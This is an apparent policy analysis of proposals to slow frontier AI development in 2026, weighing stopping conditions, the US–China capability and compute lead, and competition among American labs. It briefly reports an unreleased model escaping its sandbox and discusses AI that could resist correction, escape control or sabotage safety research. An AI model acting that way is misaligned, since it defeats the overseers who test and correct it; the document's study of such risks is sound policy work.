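| Anthropic's promise to stop, November 2026 | Not stated | Belief that safe AI is impossible | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated |

Some proposals ask for a particular national lead and others set an exact trigger for slowing down, but none does both. No one says how large a lead the United States would need before it began to slow down, so a government can always decide that its lead is still too short.

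### What makes a stopping condition usable

A stopping condition is meant to make a leader stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. Four features make it more likely to work.

People with different interests must be able to agree on whether the condition for slowing down has been met. They can count 60 days, but they might argue for months about whether the intelligence explosion has reached a critical moment. Even the waiting period needs a definition of "significantly greater capabilities". Without one, a company could avoid the wait by building a series of slightly better models, none of which was enough of an improvement to trigger it.

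The leader should also announce its condition for slowing down beforehand. Executives who choose a threshold after training a powerful new model will know exactly how much money and advantage they would lose under each option. Early notice also gives regulators time to prepare their tests and a foreign rival a chance to adopt the same rule.

Someone outside the company has to check for breaches. The company's staff know the model best, but they may own company shares, and their managers want to release the product. Embedded evaluators would help, but if they can only report a breach, someone else still has to act on it.

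Finally, a leader that ignores the condition must face a consequence, such as a fine, a blocked release or a rival's decision to resume its own work. Otherwise, the condition is little more than the leader's own prediction that it will behave well.

The next table applies these tests to the proposals with some kind of stopping condition. Anthropic's *2028* has none, and Greenblatt describes how much time would be available in different situations rather than what should trigger a stop. "Partly" means the proposal has a weak or incomplete form of the feature.

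| Condition | Measurable | Announced beforehand | Checked by outsiders | Costly to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's delay at critical moments | No | No | No | No |
| Plan A's shared capability ceiling | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B's slowest safe pace | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Waiting period, if it became law | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
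| Anthropic's promise to stop | No | Partly | No | No |

Plan A and the legal waiting period do best. Both would need governments to act first, and Plan A would need the Chinese government as well. Plan A's ceiling is rated only "partly" for measurement because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell whether a system has reached the level of a human genius. If a country broke the agreement, its rival would stop holding back and might destroy its data centres, since the scenario deliberately leaves each side able to destroy the other's compute.

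Anthropic's trial is the only condition in the table that a company has already adopted. Embedded evaluators could notice a breach, and a breach would embarrass the company, but Anthropic calls the trial an experiment and can end it. Adopting it does not seem to have been costly, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

The promise to stop would require far more of Anthropic than a two-week wait, but it is much harder to apply. Outsiders cannot observe what a company believes, and people whose careers and fortunes depend on building AI have strong reasons to keep believing they can build it safely. Anthropic could make the promise usable by naming test results that would count against that belief, letting the embedded evaluators run the tests, and saying in advance which work would stop.

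## How far ahead the United States is

Recent estimates mostly put the best American models three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and US compute at seven to nine times China's. The model lead is shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for by 2028. The model comparisons cover released models, but companies also have unreleased ones that outsiders cannot test.

### Months between comparable models

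The usual way to measure the lead is to find the American model that a new Chinese model matches, then count the months between their releases. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro appeared level with American models that were only two months old.

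CAISI used a method from exam design that rates the ability of models and the difficulty of tasks on the same scale. A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the difficulty. CAISI fitted this curve to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

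DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed mainly because they used different tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a non-public test of rewriting software in another programming language, but 97 to 100 on a set of competition mathematics problems. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. But CAISI is not neutral. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, it described advancing American leadership in AI as part of its work.

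By summer the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February in cyber skills, a lag of about six months overall and four in cyber. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tests. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. The two institutes tested only cyber skills and did not estimate the gap in months.

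Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In November 2026, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. DeepSeek's own researchers estimated three to six months in internal discussions in October, according to Parekh's summary of reporting by The Information. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives three to 12 months, based on models from early 2026. Huxiu published a Chinese translation of the report in September (*美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, 2026).

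| Estimate | Date | Basis | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 16 benchmarks, some non-public | About 8 months |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Outside estimates | At least several months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Updated benchmarks | About 6 months, or 4 in cyber |
| DeepSeek researchers, via Parekh | October 2026 | Internal discussion | 3–6 months |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Not stated | 6–9 months |

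Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in test scores rather than months. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily was reporting about 3 percent, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such figures can fall while the lag in months stays the same, because strong models all score near the top of an easy test.

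Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, where every degree is the same size. Measuring a lead in months avoids part of this problem, since the tester only has to decide which older model the new one matches. But the amount of progress in a month also varies. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. An eight-month lag today is therefore a gap of nearly twice as many points on that index as an eight-month lag in 2023.

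### Compute

In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* credited the United States with 77 percent of compute capacity and China with 12 percent, a ratio of about six to one. Wang's figure for November 2026 is about seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) estimates nine to one. Anthropic cites a study that predicts 11 to one if Washington tightens its controls. The four ratios may not cover the same chips, so the rising numbers are only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

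A national total shows how many chips a country has but not who uses them. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models reach customers. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. RAND notes that even American companies need only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. China can therefore train a few strong models with a small share of the world's chips, but it has less left over for testing research ideas and serving customers.

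### Models that outsiders cannot see

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them. OpenAI scrapped a release in September over safety concerns. Suppose an American company keeps a model to itself for four months before release, and a Chinese company releases a matching model one month after building it. If the releases are eight months apart, the American company built its model 11 months earlier. The gap between releases would instead overstate the American lead if the Chinese company held its model back for longer.

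The secrecy that protects a lead also makes it harder to measure, because even outsiders with special access cannot report everything they see. The testing organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers.

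The companies have begun to publish some internal figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. None of these measurements shows how capable an unreleased model is.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's in response. Loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Comparing countries this way would also require figures from Chinese companies.

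### Whether a compute advantage can pay for caution

In his October paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it without endangering its national security. In his version, companies would cap the compute they use for research while continuing to deploy AI. He concludes that the United States could do this safely because its real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute. Its research lead is only a few months, and China could steal much of that overnight.

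He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because some experiments depend on the results of others and cannot run in parallel. By these numbers, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different model, developed by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With the same labour and 3.5 times the compute, research goes about 1.8 times as fast, close to Parrack's figure. The advantage would be larger if the extra chips also ran more AI researchers.

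By Parrack's numbers, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers. If it used twice as much research compute as its rival, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would still grow. In either case, it could devote compute to safety without giving up any of its lead. But its lead would shrink if it worked more slowly than its rival. Spare compute could not substitute for time if alignment research needed two years at a fixed level of capability.

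Recent estimates of the Chinese lag are hard to reconcile with the United States advancing 1.9 times as fast as China. If the two countries worked independently, that difference in speed would add nearly six months to the lag every year. CAISI's estimate instead fell from eight months in spring to six in summer. Perhaps American companies used much of their extra compute to serve customers, or Chinese companies saved work by copying American results. The second explanation would mean that the American compute advantage is real but that Chinese companies share some of its benefits.

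Parrack adds that a slower pace might lose little time overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Slower development would save that time only if it prevented such accidents, and nobody has yet shown that it would.

He also considers three ways his argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. Four Chinese companies of equal size would together have slightly more compute than an American company with 3.5 times as much as any one of them. The national totals make this less worrying. If China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match it with about 6 percent of its own, and would have about 17 times as much as China left for running AI. That calculation assumes only one American effort to match China's. If three competing American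 companies each matched the pooled Chinese effort, the United States would have 15 times as much as China left for running AI, and each company would need enough compute of its own to do it.

Export controls might also fail while the United States was slowing down. An analysis Anthropic cites suggests that Chinese factories could not quickly supply the extra chips China would need. It puts Huawei's production, measured by total computing power, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China would have to get most of the extra chips from the United States and its allies, whose governments can restrict sales. If the controls failed, an American president could let companies return to full speed, but could not take back chips that China had already bought.

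Finally, the United States might misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead. Parrack thinks rough parity would still leave the United States in a strong position, because it could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces, and could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker. This is reassuring if the two countries' systems are about equally good, but much less so if Aschenbrenner is right that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be decisive, because the side with better systems might then defeat a larger number of worse ones.

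### Better methods or more chips

Compute may matter less than Parrack thinks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has produced most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of their compute were typically too high. If a frontier model needs less compute than outsiders thought, a country with a ninth as many chips can more easily train one, provided it knows how.

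Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test ideas, so the country with more chips should discover better methods sooner. A country that copies a method may also gain less from it than the country that invented it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods work much better in large training runs. In his made-up example, a technique multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. A Chinese company that copied the technique but could not do the large run would get little from it.

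Both accounts can be right, because compute helps a country find better methods, which produce most of the visible progress. But a rival can copy a method far more easily than it can build a chip factory, so the part of the lead that comes from algorithms is hard to protect.

### How a rival can catch up without inventing anything

Theft is the quickest way for China to close the gap. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, China would immediately have an equally capable model, though its engineers might not know how to build the next one. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study to support his view that frontier companies are not on course to secure themselves against a determined state. He counts time to improve security as a benefit of pacing.

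Stolen or copied methods help a rival more slowly, since it still has to train its own model, but it doesn't have to find out for itself which ideas fail. Some methods also spread when companies publish them or when researchers take what they know to a new employer.

Distillation lets a follower copy some of a stronger model's abilities using only the model's answers, without access to its weights. In May, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of staying close to the American frontier partly through large-scale distillation attacks, which it has a commercial interest in stopping.

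How much of China's progress comes from distillation is uncertain. The DeepSeek researchers whose estimates Parekh relays thought the lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. By their estimate, distillation shortens the lag by three to six months. They made the estimate in private, so they had little reason to exaggerate for the public. American companies have policed distillation much more aggressively since September, and Chinese researchers report that the newest models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

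Chinese companies get access to chips through legal sales, smuggling and rental abroad. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. After the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, renting chips in foreign data centres became more popular. Parekh reports that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips this way and relied on rented chips to train Kimi K3. Since 19 November, American rules have required data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to have licences if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing sites have 90 days to comply, so the effect on Chinese models will not be clear before 2027.

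### How much of the lead a country could spend

A simple formula shows how a lead in months turns into time for safety:

T = G / v − R

T, the spendable time, is the number of months the leader can stop capability work. G is the gap between the leader and the rival in months of ordinary progress, and v is the rival's speed relative to ordinary progress while the leader waits. R is the reserve, meaning that the leader starts work again R months before the rival would catch up. The formula is illustrative, and the values below are not measurements.

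If the leader has a gap of eight months and a reserve of one month, and the rival keeps to ordinary speed (v = 1), the leader can stop for 8 / 1 − 1 = 7 months. If the rival goes three times as fast, it can stop for only 8 / 3 − 1, or about 1.7 months. The table gives T for other gaps with the same one-month reserve.

| Gap (G) | Rival at half speed (v = 0.5) | Ordinary speed (v = 1) | Triple speed (v = 3) |
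|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 months | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| 8 months | 15 months | 7 months | 1.7 months |
| 24 months | 47 months | 23 months | 7 months |

Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would fit within an eight-month lead if the rival worked at ordinary speed. Against a rival three times as fast, the same delay would require a 21-month lead. Theft of the model weights would shorten the lead. If it cut the lead from eight months to one, the leader would have no time for any delay unless the rival then worked slower than ordinary speed.

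The rival's speed, v, is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Recursive self-improvement could raise it well above 1 if Chinese models became good enough to do much of their developers' research. But a follower that learns from the leader may slow down when the leader does. *America First* argues that measures to pace American models would probably also slow open models elsewhere. If an American pause halved the speed of Chinese companies, an eight-month lead would allow 15 months of safety work.

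## How much safety extra months can buy

Fifteen months of safety work might remove most of the danger from advanced AI or very little of it, depending on how productive the research is. No one has measured that productivity, as the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A short delay makes AI much safer if productivity is high, but if it is low, the same improvement takes years, and a country could use up its whole lead before achieving it.

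### What people would do with the time

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) names three abilities that safe development depends on: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and holding back when necessary. A pause is a way of holding back, and people have to use the time to improve the other two abilities. The table lists five uses of a pause, with a rough judgment of what limits each.

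| Use of a pause | What limits it most |
|---|---|
| Studying the strongest models | Time with a finished model, then compute |
| Fixing training methods | Time, because each repair needs another round of training and testing |
| Securing model weights | Skilled people |
| Outside evaluation | Skilled people, access and a lack of proven methods |
| Public decisions | Time |

Researchers who find a flaw in a model have to work out the cause, change the training method, retrain and test the result, in that order, even if they have extra staff. Extra compute lets them try several repairs in parallel, but Gan assumes the returns diminish quickly. In Gan's model of a frontier company, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff also learn by watching models they have already deployed. Under these assumptions, giving safety research 20 times as much compute makes learning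 only 2.7 times as fast.

Companies may have a lot of room to do more safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates its plan with a company that puts 64 percent of its compute into capability research and 4 percent into research that does not advance capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates that if a company moved compute from customers to safety research and left capability research alone, a 75 percent risk of catastrophe would fall to 51 percent, and a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. Customers would lose services worth about two months of normal use, but the national lead would not shrink because no new capability would arrive late.

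Security work needs specialists more than chips, and they can do much of it while model training continues. Outside evaluation also needs specialists and can be slow. METR spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team interviewed about 15 employees and still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR was studying the speed of research, not the safety of a particular model, but an equally thorough safety review would not fit into Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

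Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. More evaluators would not solve this deeper problem. Until researchers solve it, evaluators can report bad signs but cannot reliably certify that such a model is safe.

Amodei also wants extra time for the public to debate how society should use AI. More compute or staff wouldn't speed up that debate much, and legislatures usually take much longer than a waiting period of two or three months to pass a major law.

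### Pausing early or late

Extra time late in development is attractive because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves, or similar ones, and capable models can help with the work. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) want companies to advance when they have a strong safety case, partly because this leaves more time with AI systems good enough to contribute to safety research.

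But stopping late in development would require a company to shelve its most valuable product, and a government might have to do without its best cyber weapon. Westover expects strong pressure to keep going, and thinks auditors faced with confusing evidence would probably let dangerous models through. He compares waiting until the dangerous stage to stop with driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected.

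In Gan's model, about three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month period. The period starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI if companies go at full speed.

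In the basic version of the model, a 12-month pause works best right at the start. If the company moves its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. The lessons from an early pause make every later AI model safer, while a company that pauses late has already taken some of the risk without them. Pausing also carries some risk, because existing AI models stay in use and could still escape control. By month 16, a pause adds more danger than it removes if safety research gets only its usual share of compute.

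A later pause reduces risk more if stronger models make safety research more productive and old lessons go out of date. Suppose research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to pause is then around month nine, but this lowers the risk to only 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start.

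This result is compatible with Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. The "early" pause in Gan's model happens when AI can already do all of a software engineer's work, so researchers have far more to study than they had in 2023.

### How much delay the proposed rules would produce

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several measures would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. On 1 December, Lifland published the estimates for waiting periods and for Anthropic's training delay. Larsen and Dean made the estimate for a compute cap.

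| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
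| 15 percent cap on compute for capability work | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period does more because it repeatedly forces researchers to use an older, less helpful AI model. The lost progress builds up, which is presumably why the waiting period delays the later milestone more.

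In his figures for the 60 to 90 day period, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably produce a shorter delay. The 14-day figures depend on the rule applying throughout the period of rapid progress, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

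Lifland stresses that the waiting-period estimates are highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. The forecasts behind them have also changed a lot. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Yet *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts was July 2027. That post adapts the project's model by assuming that AI improves more slowly at research whose results are hard to check, and this one change moves the date from June 2027 to February 2029.

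Such rules delay development less in Gan's model than in Lifland's estimates. In Gan's model, delaying development by a year would require limiting researchers to models 21 months out of date. Scaling up Lifland's estimates proportionally would suggest a waiting period of only about seven months. A regulator who used either model to choose a waiting period could miss the intended delay by a wide margin.

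*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) recommends combining a compute cap with a waiting period if politics allows, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period works better over the long term. Even so, Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as the US–China agreement in Plan A.

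### One or two years, or many

Amodei's estimate of a year or two is for reducing the risk greatly, and Lifland's estimate of many years is for making it very low, so both could be right. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which Gan uses, a system of enforced risk limits takes up about a year of lead and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. That is a large reduction, but few people would call a 40 percent chance acceptable.

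Amodei and Lifland also disagree about the lower target. In November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Amodei mentions international coordination sparingly, so Lifland infers that he thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence.

Part of the gap comes from different views of what makes alignment hard. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This suggests that a well-run company could make a lot of progress in a year or two. Mowshowitz describes this view as operational excellence plus moderate caution, and complains that Amodei asserts it without argument. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems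 with today's systems. But if aligning superintelligence requires a scientific discovery, careful management may not produce one in time.

The safety gained from extra months also depends on how well lessons from today's models carry over to much stronger ones. Developers can currently notice a mistake and retrain the model, but they might not get a second chance with a system that could resist correction. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause near the start leaves a 15 percent risk if safety knowledge keeps its full value, but about 31 percent if half of it stops applying as models improve.

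The remaining disagreement is about how much AI can speed up safety research. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous ones. Lifland's estimate of many years already allows for AI help, and he calls the companies' plans for using it "nebulous".

### Whether AI speeds up safety research

The best recent evidence on research speed is about capabilities. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to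 give them more compute.

Anthropic's rules define "dramatically accelerated progress" as roughly twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The company recently told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has already met it.

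Alignment research may not have also doubled in speed. AI systems learn fastest on tasks where answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. In ronbodkin's model, AI's judgment about what is valuable, which is hard to check, improves only a sixth as fast as its judgment about which small experiments will work at a larger scale. Some alignment work is easy to check, such as getting a model to pass a particular test. It is much harder to find out whether the model would behave equally well when nobody was testing it, which is what a cautious leader most needs to know.

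Relying on AI for this work is also risky, because a misaligned model could sabotage the research or shape its successor to share its own goals. Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting companies to models that finished training about nine months earlier, partly to delay when AI could do this. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to capability research, so staff can still use a new model for safety research during that time. This could give safety work a small head start if the model is trustworthy enough to help.

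### What leads of 2, 8 and 24 months would cover

The table uses Gan's model to compare leads of different lengths. Each pause's length comes from the formula for spendable time, with China at ordinary speed and a one-month reserve. The pause comes at the start of the 18-month period, when full-speed development would carry a 75 percent risk. Under the table's assumptions, safety research becomes no easier or harder over time, and its lessons keep their full value. In the third column, safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute during the pause. In the last column, it also gets the 50 percent that normally goes to capability research.

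| Lead | Length of pause | Risk with usual safety compute | Risk with capability compute moved to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 month | 72% | 68% |
| 8 months | 7 months | 54% | 32% |
| 24 months | 23 months | 19% | 3% |

These figures illustrate one set of assumptions, and many people would start from a much lower risk. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent, an eight-month lead would lower it to about 6 percent with the usual safety compute, or 3 percent with the larger share.

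A two-month lead is far too short on either Amodei's view or Lifland's. An eight-month lead also falls short of Amodei's extra year, unless China slows down when the United States does. The AI Futures Project thinks China would slow down. According to Gan, the project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the most advanced American AI stopped improving. A year would just reach the low end of Amodei's range.

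If China did not speed up, a 24-month lead would cover nearly all of the two years Amodei hopes for, but it would be much shorter than the many years Lifland has in mind. The 3 percent risk in the table would favour Amodei only if the estimate of how productive safety research is were about right, and Gan had to infer that estimate from the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the research were half as productive, the same 23-month pause would leave a risk of about 17 percent.

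## Competition among American AI companies

Several competing American companies are ahead of China, so none of them can use the whole national lead by pausing alone. Suppose the leading company, A, is eight months ahead of China and two months ahead of its closest American rival, B. If A alone stops capability work, B catches up after two months, and the national lead shrinks to six months because no American company has advanced the frontier in that time. If A stays stopped, B then starts advancing the frontier. The United States keeps its six-month lead, but A can't use it to delay more dangerous systems, because B is building them.

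The nearest company that keeps working sets the limit. The table assumes that every company still working keeps to its ordinary speed.

| Who stops | Nearest company still working | Time before it draws level |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 months |
| A and B | C | 4 months |
| Every American company | The best Chinese company | 8 months |

Losing first place would matter less to the leading company if it trusted its rival to stop at the same danger. The leader would lose customers, but AI development would still pause. If it expects the rival to be less careful, it has a safety reason to stay ahead as well as a commercial one.

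### How close the companies are

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He can see Anthropic's unreleased models but not his rivals', so the domestic gap could be somewhat wider or narrower than he thinks.

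If the gap is three months, the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run is about half of it, which is why Amodei calls the delay "very substantial." But Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, no safety incident prompted Anthropic to delay the model, and the company will extend the delay if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Competitors deciding whether to match the delay face the same doubt, which embedded evaluators could settle.

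### What keeps them moving

Anthropic told investors that it could eventually sell into a market worth $30 trillion, and Karpf notes that it had made a profit for two quarters in a row by September. He believes Amodei's worries are sincere but points out that they did not lead Amodei to postpone Anthropic's share offering. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Anthropic now has public shareholders who may object if it falls behind.

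OpenAI was also preparing to go public, at a valuation above a trillion dollars. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay the offering. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin treats the expected market reaction as a strong reason for both companies to keep going. AI shares did fall after several chief executives called for a slowdown, but Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a delay in November. Investors may fear a slowdown of the whole industry more than a short delay at one company, although two days of trading are weak evidence.

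Companies have also committed enormous sums to chips and data centres, and they will recoup the money only if customers keep buying better AI. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of US economic output in 2027. A slowdown large enough to hurt the companies would probably hurt the wider economy too, so the government also has a reason to resist one.

Even so, chips are scarce. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing users of its GPT-6 Astra model were straining its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that short of computing capacity gives up paying customers whenever it moves some of it to safety research.

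Staff can leave if their employer slows down. Karpf puts entry-level pay at Anthropic at around $400,000 and reports that rivals offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure packages. In June Google's shares fell by nearly 7 percent in a day after competitors hired two of its best-known researchers, John Jumper and Noam Shazeer (AI科技大本营, *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called such moves normal and said Google still had the broadest research team in the industry. Departing researchers also take their knowledge with them, which helps explain why no American company stays far ahead for long.

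Competition for staff can favour caution too. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to let the companies they turned down know why. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. Amodei's evidence also concerns practices that a rival can adopt without falling behind, unlike a long halt.

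### From the September warnings to December

OpenAI had slowed its AI training before the public debate began. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where engineers test it.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed him. By 11 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that they might not agree.

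Amodei's first essay on pacing came out the next day. Within 24 hours, leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had expressed support. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said turning towards safety would have downsides but would be worth it to keep people confident that American companies were building AI responsibly. Hassabis was more guarded, saying that the "direction is correct" but the details need refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

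Martin describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slower race but none wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage. That would explain why the chief executives agreed so quickly in public but did so little together afterwards. Leicht warned at the time that part of the industry had not joined in, and that if a single major developer carried on, the risk could remain almost as high.

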